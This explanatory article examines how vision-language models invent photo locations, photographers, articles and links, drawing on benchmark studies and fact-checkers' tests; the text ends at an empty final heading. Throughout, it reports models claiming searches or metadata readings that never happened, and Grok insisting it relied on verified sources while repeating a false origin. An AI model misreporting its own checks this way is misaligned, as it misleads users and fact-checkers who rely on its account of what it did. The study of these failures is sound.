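# Invented Locations and Sources: How Vision-Language Models Fabricate Where Photos Come From

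## What does it mean for a model to invent a location or a source?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models, and people routinely show them photos and ask where they come from. Zhang and Wang (2026) write in *GeoContext* that they began studying the subject after one of them photographed a building while travelling and asked a VLM what it was. The model named a different, more famous building a few hundred metres away.

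The model had the right area, and most tests of this skill would barely count the mistake because they measure the distance between the answer and the true spot. But the traveller wanted to know what was standing there, and the answer was false. Famous names can mislead models in a similar way, as an example from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) shows. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave its models a photo of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both fixated on a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5's final answer was Wellington, and Opus 5's was Melbourne, Australia. The company's stronger model, Mythos 5, located the pub correctly.

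Whether to call such an answer an invention or just a mistake depends on what the model had to go on.

### What reaches the model

Before Claude processes a photo, software divides it into squares of 28 by 28 pixels. Each square becomes one "visual token", a unit of input comparable to a fragment of a word, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 tokens. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models. A model then writes its answer piece by piece, using these tokens, the user's question and what it learned in training.

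A model may receive a shrunken copy of a large photo. Claude models older than version 4.7 receive a 4K image reduced from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,456. Lettering 20 pixels high in the original shrinks to less than 8 pixels, which can make a legible street sign unreadable. Newer models receive more of the original resolution. Claude 4.7 and its successors accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leaves most photos at full size by default.

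Phones and cameras often store metadata in the image file, including the time, the device and sometimes GPS coordinates. Both companies say their models never receive this metadata, and OpenAI says its models do not receive the original file name either. So when a chatbot reports a date "from the metadata", either a separate tool read the metadata or it was never read.

### Geolocation, provenance and reverse image search

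Geolocation means working out where a photo was taken from what it shows. The practice is older than computers. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Frederick Cook's claim to have made the first ascent of Denali in 1906 was discredited, partly because the photo he offered as proof of reaching the summit turned out to show another mountain. Today investigative journalists use geolocation, as do players of GeoGuessr, a game in which they guess the location of Google Street View scenes.

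Models have become good at working out where a photo was taken. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) describes a test of current models, run for the investigative group Bellingcat in October 2026, on 52 photos that had never appeared online. The best models placed more than half of the photos within 25 kilometres of the true location, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time. A model that gets the area right can still invent a street or building within it.

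Provenance is broader than location and includes an image's date, photographer and first publication. Road markings and vegetation may indicate the country, and a banner may indicate the date, but nothing in the picture shows who took it unless it carries a credit or a watermark. Without one, a model can identify the photographer only from an outside source or from information retained from training on the published picture.

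The usual outside source is a reverse image search, which compares the photo with an index of other images. Tools such as Google's image search and TinEye turn the photo's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for a match in the index. If a news site has run the photo, the search finds that page, which often names the photographer.

Chatbots have mostly searched by description instead. When Columbia University's Tow Center tested seven of them on press photos, the models generally put the picture into words and then searched the web for those words, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). Many photos can fit the same description, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one hit by shelling in Ukraine because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. A fingerprint search would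 not confuse the two rooms, but it would find nothing for a photo that someone posted a minute ago. In that case, reasoning from visible clues may be the only option. By August 2025 the division was no longer strict, as GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and returned links to pages that contained the photo.

### Five errors that go by the name of hallucination

People use "hallucination" for almost anything false in a model's answer. For photos it covers at least five different errors.

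- An ordinary wrong guess: the model misjudges what a clue means. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech country road in Germany because it took a roadside post for the standard German type.
- Precision beyond the evidence: the answer is finer than the picture allows. From a blurry bus stop in Ukraine, the same model named a street in a particular village.
- An invented visual clue: the answer cites something that the photo does not show, such as a road sign with text in a certain language.
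- An invented check: the answer reports a search or a reading that never took place. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have extracted metadata from a screenshot that contained none.
- An invented photographer or article: the answer names a source that has nothing to do with the picture. Copilot credited the same screenshot, a photo of the Myanmar earthquake, to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

The examples of the road, the bus stop and the signs come from a study that Talreja and colleagues published in January 2026. The Copilot answers come from the Tow Center's 2025 test.

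Fabrication is a narrower term than hallucination. It means a specific claim, presented as fact, that neither the image nor any retrieved source supports, and it does not imply intent to deceive. Of the five errors, only the wrong guess from a real clue is not a fabrication, though the distinction is not always clear. A type of roadside post used in several countries supports only a shortlist, so a firm answer of "Germany" already goes slightly beyond the evidence. The traveller's building was a wrong guess if the photo showed enough to tell it from its neighbours, but a fabrication if the façade looked like dozens of others in the district, because the photo then could not support any building name.

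An AI-generated picture removes the doubt, because it has no true location to find. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP in Uruguay asked Gemini about such an image of a woman. Gemini called it authentic and made up details about her identity and the likely place, according to an AFP story, eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*

An invented source may also name a real outlet. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked ChatGPT 5 about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. The reply matched the video to footage that the Israeli news outlet N12 had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. N12 exists, but the match was false. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the consumer app, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the video file. That is a fair point about how often ordinary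 users would see such an error, but it does little to defend the answer, because if the model never had the footage, it had even less basis for claiming a match.

The distinctions matter because people have to catch each error in a different way. They can catch a wrong guess by checking a map, and an invented clue by looking for the sign in the photo. To catch an invented check, they need a record of the tools the chatbot actually used, which they may not be able to see. They will discover that an article is invented only if they try to find it.

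### Right answers with invented support

A correct answer can contain any of these fabrications. In the Ukrainian bus stop example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the lettering on the stop as very faint and blurry, yet read out enough Cyrillic letters to derive the name of a nearby town, Zolotonosha. It then named the village and the street, and said that a search on Google Maps had confirmed the exact location. The model had no access to Google Maps or any other tool in this experiment, so the search never happened. But the photo does come from Ukraine, so a test that scores the country marks the answer as correct.

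*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls this pattern "right-answer-wrong-logic". The "logic" is the reasoning chain, the clues and inferences that a person or a model gives for a location. In a good chain, even a non-expert can check that the clues, such as lane markings or utility poles, are in the picture.

A plausible chain of clues is very weak evidence that a model found them in the photo. Talreja and colleagues gave a language model the city and country of each photo, but not the photo itself, and asked for the clues. The model wrote them from general knowledge of what such places look like. A model that has settled on a country can do the same when it has the photo, by listing what one would expect to see there. If the country is right, some of those items will be in the photo.

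A correct answer with invented support is therefore nearly useless to a fact-checker as evidence. The place may be right, but the fact-checker cannot publish the reasons or tell from the answer whether the model's next one will be right.

### Confidence, calibration and declining to answer

Chatbots also signal how sure they are, with a number, such as 90 percent, or a phrase, such as "likely" or "this is definitely". This stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the answers are right, a property called calibration. A model is well calibrated at 80 percent confidence if about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at that level are right, and overconfident if only 50 are.

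Calibration and accuracy are different. A model that is right three times in ten and always states 30 percent confidence is a poor geolocator with excellent calibration, and its users know not to rely on it. Zhang and Wang are more worried about the opposite case, an accurate model with poor calibration. A platform can send low-confidence answers to a human and let the rest through, so low-confidence errors do limited damage. But if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, no confidence cut-off will separate wrong answers from right ones. The Tow Center's testers saw both kinds of mismatch, with wrong answers stated confidently and right ones hedged with "appears to be".

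A confidence figure also applies to only one claim. A model can be 95 percent sure of the country and unsure of the street, which is why Zhang and Wang's answer form has separate confidence fields. A high figure for the place doesn't show that the clues are real, either. The bus stop answer could have given a perfectly calibrated figure for "Ukraine" and still described a search that nobody ran.

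When an answer would be doubtful, a model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by answering only at a coarser level, such as the country. In Bellingcat's test, the fast version of the commercial tool GeoSeer refused four of the 52 photos as unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral Large 4 refused one for lack of information. A model that abstains on the city can still be wrong about the country. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with the Czech road, stating that the image did not allow it to name a city but getting the country wrong.

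Abstaining makes a model less useful, so researchers track coverage, the share of questions a model answers when it is allowed to abstain. A model that answers only two photos in 52 and gets both right makes no errors but is of little use. The form of the question can also force a model to guess. Zhang and Wang's main test deliberately asked for a building and offered no "unknown" option, so a model had to name a building even if it couldn't identify the one in the photo.

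### Why a precise mistake does more harm than a vague one

A cautious chatbot asked about a picture of a starving child might reply that the photo could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. The researcher Diesbach gives roughly this example in an AFP story carried by Digital Journal. Such a reply doesn't help a fact-checker, but it doesn't do much harm either, because the fact-checker still knows that the question is open.

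In the summer of 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, where a photo of a young girl begging for food came from. The photo showed a girl in Gaza, and an account with nearly two million followers had shared it on X, according to the German broadcaster DW. Grok replied that the photo dated from 10 August 2014 and showed a Yazidi girl near Sinjar mountain in Iraq. Many users then repeated the claim, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *Fact-Check Dispatch*. The exact date and named mountain made the answer look like an entry in a photo archive, and people treated it as one.

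Unlike a vague answer, such a claim can be disproved, but this takes work because someone has to search the archive it points to. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, from Australia's AAP FactCheck, describes a search through pictures that Reuters photographers took of Yazidi refugees in 2014. The search found one of a girl of similar age and with similar features, but none that matched the photo from Gaza.

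Invented locations also harm people who did their job properly. Grok wrongly identified an AFP photo of a starving child, taken in Gaza in July 2025, as one from Yemen in 2016, and internet users turned on the French newspaper Libération as a result. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) shows that Grok gave the same false origin for pictures Jehad Alshrafi took in Gaza for the Associated Press in July 2025.

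A named street is still easier to test than "somewhere in Europe", and Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told CJR that a model's reasoning has value when it offers a clue that someone can verify. Such clues help a trained checker with time to spare, but they help much less on a breaking story, where a wrong place also misdirects the steps that follow. In the Tow Center's test, models that got the location wrong often got the date and the photographer wrong too. A checker who starts from ChatGPT's account of the Glasgow fire would look up an outlet, a date and a street in the wrong country.

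## How precise can a model's answer be before it outruns the evidence?

An answer that names a street also implies a city and a country, so researchers can score it at several levels. The share of correct answers drops sharply as the levels get more specific.

In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues measured the drop with IMAGEO-Bench, a benchmark they published in August 2025. They gave photos to ten models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three versions of Gemini, and allowed no metadata or outside tools. For each photo, a model had to give an address and coordinates. The researchers checked the address against the true one and calculated the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the model's coordinates and the real spot.

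The benchmark has three sets of photos. The largest contains 6,152 street scenes from 396 cities in 123 countries, after the researchers removed scenes without useful clues. Another contains 2,929 photos that Google Maps users posted of restaurants, hotels, parks and similar places in the United States. The smallest contains 220 photos that came from the researchers' own collections and had never been public.

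Gemini 2.5 Pro named places more accurately than the other models. On the street scenes, it named the right country for 92.4% of the photos and the right city for 44.1%, so for nearly half of the photos it named the right country but the wrong city. Its median error was 4.2 km. On the American points of interest, it named the right state for 49.5% of the photos and the right city for 26.4%, and its median error rose to 150 km. Many of those photos show interiors, with no street sign or skyline visible.

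However, the form of the answer stayed the same. A latitude with four decimal places is specific to about 11 metres, whether the photo shows a shop with its name over the door or a hotel corridor. A reader can't tell from the digits how much of that precision came from the photo.

### Why the average error is fifty times the median

Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error on the street scenes was 4.2 km, so half of its answers were closer than that and half were farther off. Its mean error was much higher, at 216 km, because the mean, unlike the median, depends on how far off the farther half were.

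Suppose a model misses 39 photos by 4 km each and a fortieth by 8,500 km. Its median error is 4 km and its mean error is 216 km. The real distribution was certainly less tidy, but a gap of this size requires some very large misses, which the median doesn't reflect. For someone checking a single photo, the median describes a typical result, but the much larger mean is a reason to consider that the answer may be on the wrong continent.

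### The right spot with the wrong address

An answer can also be close to the true spot but name the wrong city. Half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 4.2 km of the true spot, yet only 44.1% had the right city. If both figures cover the same photos, at least 5.9% of the answers were within 4.2 km and still named the wrong city. This can easily happen near a municipal boundary, where a model may name the big city while the official record lists the suburb. An answer can also name the right city and be far from the true spot, because two points in one large city may be 30 km apart.

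The disagreement is clearer with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It had smaller distance errors on the street scenes than Gemini 2.5 Pro (median 3.5 km, mean 161 km), but it named the right city less often (38.1%) and the right country much less often (82.6%). One possible reason is that a model writes the address and the coordinates as separate parts of its answer, and nothing forces them to match. Missing answers may also contribute. A failed reply has no coordinates to measure, so if a model fails on the hardest photos, its distance errors will look smaller than they should.

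So "accurate to within 4 km" doesn't mean that the place name is right, and most users read the place name.

### Bellingcat's Ferris wheel

In Bellingcat's 2025 tests, people judged the whole answer instead of measuring a distance. In June 2025, its researchers tried 20 models on 25 of their own holiday photos and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). The best model was o4-mini-high.

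For the second round, in August 2025, Bellingcat dropped five photos that it had since published and compared 24 models on the rest. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a scale from 0 to 10, on which 10 meant an accurate and specific identification, such as a neighbourhood or a trail, and 0 meant no attempt. An answer that the location couldn't be determined therefore got the lowest mark. That is reasonable for finding a useful assistant, but the ranking can't show which models limit their answers to what the photo supports.

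One photo showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right but named Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier. The picture supported "a Dutch beach resort", but the dunes were evidence against Scheveningen. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking did worse and put the beach in France. Only Google's AI Mode, a search product built on a version of Gemini 2.5, named Noordwijk.

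AI Mode ranked first overall, and GPT-5 did much worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn. Bellingcat found that even the best tools, including AI Mode, sometimes confidently gave the wrong location. All of these models now have successors, and Bellingcat tested a newer generation in October 2026.

### When a web search fails to help

A search engine should supply the evidence that a photo lacks. Qian, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Where on Earth?* (October 2025). They ran 13 models on EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 images, and tested some of the models both with and without web search.

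Models had to identify the country shown in each of 500 panoramas from four options, and the wrong options were mostly neighbouring countries. The researchers had filtered out easy scenes, such as those with national flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro without search did best, at 68.4%. Turning search on lowered accuracy by 1.7% on average and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. A scene such as a road through scrubland has few details to search for. In one case, GPT-4o without search identified the right country from the trees and the style of fencing, but with search it overlooked both and got the answer wrong.

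The other 310 images came from videos in which people work out a location step by step, so a person had already shown that the clues were sufficient. Answers were either coordinates or addresses. For addresses, the researchers gave credit level by level from the top and stopped at the first mistake. If a question covers five levels from province to street, an answer with the right province and city but the wrong county scores 0.4, even if the street is right.

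Search helped more here, raising the address scores by about 6.5% in relative terms, but its effect on the coordinates was mixed. On the photos from YouTube videos, search raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers within 1 km from 47% to 57% but lowered the share within 200 km from 86% to 81%. The model got close to the right spot more often, but it also chose the wrong region more often. With o3, search left the 1 km figure almost unchanged and cut the 200 km figure from 84% to 74%. There were only about a hundred such photos, so a small number of answers accounts for each change.

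澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by a Chinese news outlet known in English as The Paper, suggests that if a model's first candidate is wrong, further searching tends to turn up more material in favour of the wrong place. A harbour town, for example, will usually have a pier, a promenade and a municipal document that mentions both. The document confirms that the town has a pier, but not that it is the pier in the photo.

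### Photos the models cannot have seen

A model may have been trained on a public photo along with a caption that names the place. A correct answer may then be recalled from training, in which case it is little evidence of how well the model can locate a new photo. For this reason, several 2026 tests used unpublished photos.

*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, April 2026) tested models on 100 private photos, most of them from Europe and a few from Mexico. When simply asked for the location, Gemini 3 Pro got the country right for 93% of the photos, came within 50 km for 78% and named the exact position for 66%, though the right city could count as exact. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country less often (85%) but came within 50 km more often (83%). Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout got the country right for 66% and the exact position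 for 27%.

The drop in accuracy from country to place therefore also occurs with photos from outside public collections. It is smaller in this study than in IMAGEO-Bench, but the photos and the definition of a correct answer differ too much for a direct comparison.

In one failure, the photo showed the small harbour of Marzamemi in Sicily at sunset, with palm trees, pleasure boats and a building on an islet. Asked to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it on a particular promontory in Tyre, Lebanon. When prompted to alternate between observations and deductions, the model chose a named beach beside a named resort in Crete. Palm trees, warm light and small boats are common all around the Mediterranean, so they supported "a Mediterranean harbour" but not the more specific locations the model gave.

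### Models of late 2026

The newest models come much closer, but getting within a kilometre is still the hardest part. In September 2026 Anthropic tested several models on 6,000 geotagged photos from Flickr, after removing pictures that nobody could place. The models had no search or other tools. The table gives results for five of them.

| Model | Median error | Answers within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
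| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic compared these medians with the 151 km that the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players achieve, and concluded that models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photos. This comparison is loose because the players saw Street View scenes and could move around in them. The models could have memorised the Flickr photos, which are public, but this is unlikely because results were similar on another set of photos from after their training data ended.

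Even the best model in the table was more than a kilometre off in three answers out of four. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have practically the same median, although Kimi K3 identified the exact spot far more often. A single summary figure can't measure both how well a model identifies the region and how well it identifies the street.

Postma and Ramalho scored every answer in Bellingcat's October 2026 test twice. One score follows the GeoGuessr game and rewards the right general area, so a miss of 500 metres gets almost the same score as a miss of 5 km. The other is logarithmic, so cutting the error to a tenth raises the score by the same amount whether the error shrinks from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 metres. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within a kilometre of the correct location.

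The test by The Paper (澎湃新闻), from November 2026, was much smaller. It used ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, and allowed one attempt per tool. The free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km. Six of its answers were within a kilometre and one more was within 25 km, but the other three missed by more than that. The commercial tool GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao were less precise on most photos but scored more points overall on the GeoGuessr scale, because their results were more even. The Paper acknowledges that ten photos are too few to rank the tools.

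### The limit depends on the photo

How far a user should trust an answer about a particular picture depends on what the picture contains and how many other places look the same, so users can't judge it from any of these percentages.

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* (2026), Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues tried to separate wrong answers that have some support in the image from arbitrary ones. In April 2026 they asked nine small open models to name the country shown in each photo. For each wrong answer, they took the five most similar-looking photos in the collection and checked whether any came from the country the model had named. When Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B mistook a Malaysian scene for Singapore, all five similar photos came from Singapore, but when it mistook another Malaysian scene for Brazil, none came from Brazil. An ordinary accuracy score counts both answers as equally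 wrong, though only "Singapore" had some support in the image. The measure is rough because a country with many photos in the collection is more likely to appear among the five by chance.

In the same study, each model was asked to rank five candidate countries. On Street View scenes from GeoGuessr, Qwen3-VL-4B's first choice was right 74.8% of the time, and its five choices included the right country 88.5% of the time. So for roughly one photo in seven, the first choice was wrong but the right country was lower on the list.

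People can't reliably judge where the limit lies for a given model. Before running its test, 澎湃新闻 had fact-checkers rate each photo's difficulty from 1 to 10. The six tools did best on a Spanish scene rated 5, which all of them placed within a kilometre. The photo the checkers considered easiest showed a Los Angeles street beside the Hall of Justice, with a clear bus stop sign. It came only seventh out of ten, mainly because the free version of Gemini, running on Gemini 3, placed it in Japan.

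## What happens when a chatbot is asked who took a news photo and where it appeared?

A published press photo should be easier to trace than a holiday snapshot because the agency that distributed it keeps a caption with the place, the date and the photographer's name. A chatbot that finds the caption can copy those details.

In August 2025, the Tow Center tested seven chatbots on ten pictures by photojournalists from well-known agencies, all showing the kind of event that attracts misinformation. The chatbots were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, one running on o4-mini-high and the other on GPT-5 Thinking. The researchers asked whether each picture was real, and where, when and from whom it came. A fact-checker could find all of this fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

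Seven chatbots gave the right place, date and photographer in 14 of 280 queries (5%), according to CJR. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time, so the other six must have averaged less than 5%.

The other 266 answers failed, but not all of them were inventions. A refusal counted as a failure, as did an answer that gave the right city and day but the wrong photographer. The models identified places more accurately than dates, and dates more accurately than photographers, because of the way most of them searched.

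### How a description turns into a photographer's name

The chatbots displayed some of their search steps, and the testers could follow them. With the occasional exception of GPT-5, the process went roughly like this:

1. The model describes the picture in words, picking out details such as number plates, buildings and clothing.
2. It turns those details into search terms, reads the results and refines the terms.
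3. It settles on a news event that fits the description.
4. It looks up when the event happened and who photographed it, and attaches that date and name to the picture.

After the third step, the search is about an event, and nothing in the fourth step tests whether the picture belongs to that event.

Perplexity's Pro Search correctly identified the photographer of one news photo, but several steps had to go right. Alberto Saiz took the photo, of people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. Pro Search noticed a number plate with a white background, black characters and part of a blue European Union band, which suggested a Spanish car. It also listed stucco walls with stone or brick trim, typical of southern Europe, and the muddy brown water for which the Valencia flood became known. Searches on these clues led to the flood and the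 right date. Pro Search then searched for photographers who might have covered the flood, and identified Saiz.

Even for this photo, knowing the event wasn't enough to determine the date or the photographer, because streets stay muddy for days after a flood and a disaster of that size draws many photographers. Confirming who took the picture requires a page that shows it with its credit, not just a list of people who worked in Valencia that week. This was the only one of the ten photos for which Perplexity Pro got everything right.

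Grok's Deep Research mode picked up many of the same clues from the same photo, including the number plate and the architecture. But one person in the photo wore a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". Grok treated the words as a place name and narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. Since the other clues pointed to Europe, it answered that the photo showed floods in Venice, Italy. Later searches for the date and photographer could then only turn up Venetian floods and people who had photographed them, so the answers would be wrong even if those searches worked as intended.

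The models are otherwise good at reading text in photos. A Washington Post picture from June 2025 showed Los Angeles police firing tear gas at a "No Kings Day" protest, with the signs out of focus. Most of the models read the blurred lettering and used it to find the exact spot. A fact-checker would know immediately that lettering on a shirt, unlike lettering on a street sign, is very poor evidence of where a photo was taken.

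When o4-mini-high placed a wrecked Moroccan kitchen in Ukraine, it went wrong at the third step. Sergey Ponomarev had photographed the kitchen in Azgour for the New York Times, but the model confused his picture with Andrew Marienko's Associated Press picture of a similar kitchen in Kharkiv. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented article because the second picture exists and has a genuine caption. Someone who looked it up would discover the mistake only by comparing the two pictures.

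Chatbots can also get the date wrong even when they identify the place correctly. Most of them recognised the Vatican in a photo that Gregorio Borgia took for the Associated Press in May 2025, but they mistook Pope Leo XIV for Pope Francis or, in some cases, Benedict XVI. Leo had become pope that month, so his face was the best evidence of the date, and misidentifying him led the models to the wrong date and photographer. CJR suggests the models may have leaned towards Francis because far more pictures of him were available to train on.

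Suppose a model gets the place right for half of the photos, the date right for half of those, and the photographer right for a fifth of the photos where it got both. It would then get all three right for 5% of the photos. The Tow Center's actual breakdown may differ, but a model can be fairly good at identifying the place and still almost never give a fully correct answer.

GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes seemed to skip this process and run a real reverse image search, but it was still wrong most of the time.

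Newer models are much better at locating photos, but Bellingcat's October 2026 test can't show whether they also name photographers correctly. Postma and Ramalho asked only for coordinates, and they used unpublished photos, which have no credit to find.

In the test that 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) ran in November 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still turned details of the picture into keywords and searched for them to narrow the options. When a shop sign was legible, it searched for the name, found a place with the same name and confirmed the location from a map link on the shop's page. Doubao compared the shopfront itself with pictures of the street. Geo-sleuth, an open-source tool that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, runs a reverse image search in its first stage, before the language model examines a shortlist of places. That order would make sense for press photos, but it can't have helped much with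 pictures from colleagues' phones.

### When the chatbot finds no publication

A chatbot can also get a photo's origin wrong by calling it AI-generated. All ten of the Tow Center's pictures were authentic and widely published, yet each of the seven models made this mistake at least once. The worst, o4-mini-high, made it with six of the ten.

The models often justified the verdict by stating that no news organisation had published the picture. GPT-5 gave this reason for rejecting a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza. It wrote that a thorough reverse search had found no match at news outlets or agencies, including Reuters, and that the press would have published such a striking scene if it were real.

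The chatbot didn't find the photo, so it concluded that nobody had published it and that it was therefore fake. A search by description can easily miss a picture that is in an archive, so failing to find one is weak evidence that it was never published, or that it is fake. The argument would be reasonable if the search had been as thorough as the chatbot claimed, because a dramatic war photo that appears in no agency's archive deserves suspicion.

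The verdicts also differed between copies of the same photo. In some cases a model labelled a downloaded copy as AI-generated and a screenshot as real, and in others it did the reverse. Both copies show the same scene and have the same publication history, so at least one verdict was not based on where the photo came from.

### More searching, more answers

Several chatbots offer a mode, such as Deep Research or Extended Thinking, in which the model works longer before replying. In the Tow Center's test, where the answers were on the web, these modes produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones. Without Deep Research, the models were more likely to decline to answer or to express doubt.

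The Venetian flood and the Ukrainian kitchen both came from Deep Research modes. A longer search can correct a bad first guess if the model checks what it finds against the picture. Otherwise, the search adds detail about the wrong event. Copilot's invented report on the Myanmar earthquake photo was an extreme example of a detailed answer with no evidence to support it.

### Articles and links that lead nowhere

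Chatbots also had trouble in an earlier Tow Center test that used text excerpts from news articles instead of images, even though they had the exact words to search for. Their trouble with photos is therefore unlikely to come entirely from turning a picture into a description.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports a test run that February on eight AI search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a test version of Grok 3. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked it to name the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

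The eight tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. The scoring covered the article, the publisher and the URL, so some of these answers were only partly wrong. Pasting the excerpt into Google would have worked better than any of the tools.

Some errors involved real articles. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Other tools found the right text but linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original. That is a poor citation, but not really a fabricated one. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page.

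The dead links are closer to fabrication. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages, including 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers. CJR found that Grok often made up an address even when it had identified the article correctly, though some of the dead links may once have worked. A news site's web addresses usually contain the outlet's name and a few words from the headline, so a model can write a convincing one without having visited the page. A user who reaches an error page still doesn't know whether the article exists somewhere else.

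ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts and never declined to answer. It signalled doubt only 15 times, so at least 119 of its wrong answers came without any warning. Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler, the program that collects web pages for it.

The paid versions had the same trade-off as the research modes. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 answered more queries correctly than their free counterparts but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often. A licensing deal did not guarantee correct answers either. The San Francisco Chronicle belongs to Hearst, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT recognised only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no web address for it.

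The tools are now almost two years out of date, and the researchers gave each excerpt to each tool only once, so a repeat might have produced somewhat different figures. Search has improved since. For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, 2,100 factual questions based on same-day BBC reports. The best systems answered more than 90% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice. But a model choosing from a list can't invent a headline or a link, and the questions were about the news, not who had published it. The study therefore shows that chatbots can find recent reporting, but it doesn't measure how often they still cite pages that don't exist.

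### Photos from Gaza, summer 2025

People on X publicly ask Grok where news photos come from, and others act on its replies before anyone has checked them. On 2 August 2025, the AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, severely underweight, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When users asked Grok about the picture's origin, it misidentified it as an October 2018 photo of Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni child. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) describes how the answer spread and people accused the French politician Aymeric Caron, who had posted the photo, of disinformation.

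Grok's reply gave a name, an age, a country and a month, which is everything an agency caption has. As with the Moroccan kitchen, the description fits more than one picture. "Starving girl" could describe photos from several famines, and Grok gave the details of an older photo.

Correcting Grok didn't help for long. When users objected, it answered, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually admitted the mistake, but the next day it again said the photo was from Yemen. The researcher Louis de Diesbach told AFP that this is to be expected because a user's correction doesn't change the model's training data or its later tuning.

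AFP then asked Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, about the photo, and it also answered Yemen. Mistral has an agreement with AFP and trains its models partly on the agency's articles. But the picture was only a few days old, so Le Chat couldn't have learned about it from the archive and would have needed to look it up.

DW's *Fact check* (2025) used a Google reverse image search to trace the photo that Grok had placed near Sinjar mountain to the Associated Press. Abdel Kareem Hana took it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025, as part of a set of 11 pictures of people trying to get food at a community kitchen. Another picture in the set shows the same girl from a different angle, which is strong evidence that the photo is not a recycled picture of a Yazidi girl from 2014.

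DW also examined Grok's reply to a question under a post by US senator Bernie Sanders, who had shared pictures of a malnourished child and his mother. The user had asked only what year the images were from. Grok answered 2016, and added that they showed children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, and had nothing to do with current events in Gaza. But according to the Associated Press caption, the photo showed Naima Abu Ful and her two-year-old, Yazan, at their home in Gaza's Shati refugee camp on 23 July 2025.

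These cases became known because the answers were wrong and the subject was highly controversial, so they can't show how often Grok makes mistakes. According to AAP FactCheck, the Digital Forensic Research Lab studied more than 100,000 posts on X and concluded that Grok had struggled with fact-checking, though not specifically of photos, during the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

### Full Fact's trial, 2026

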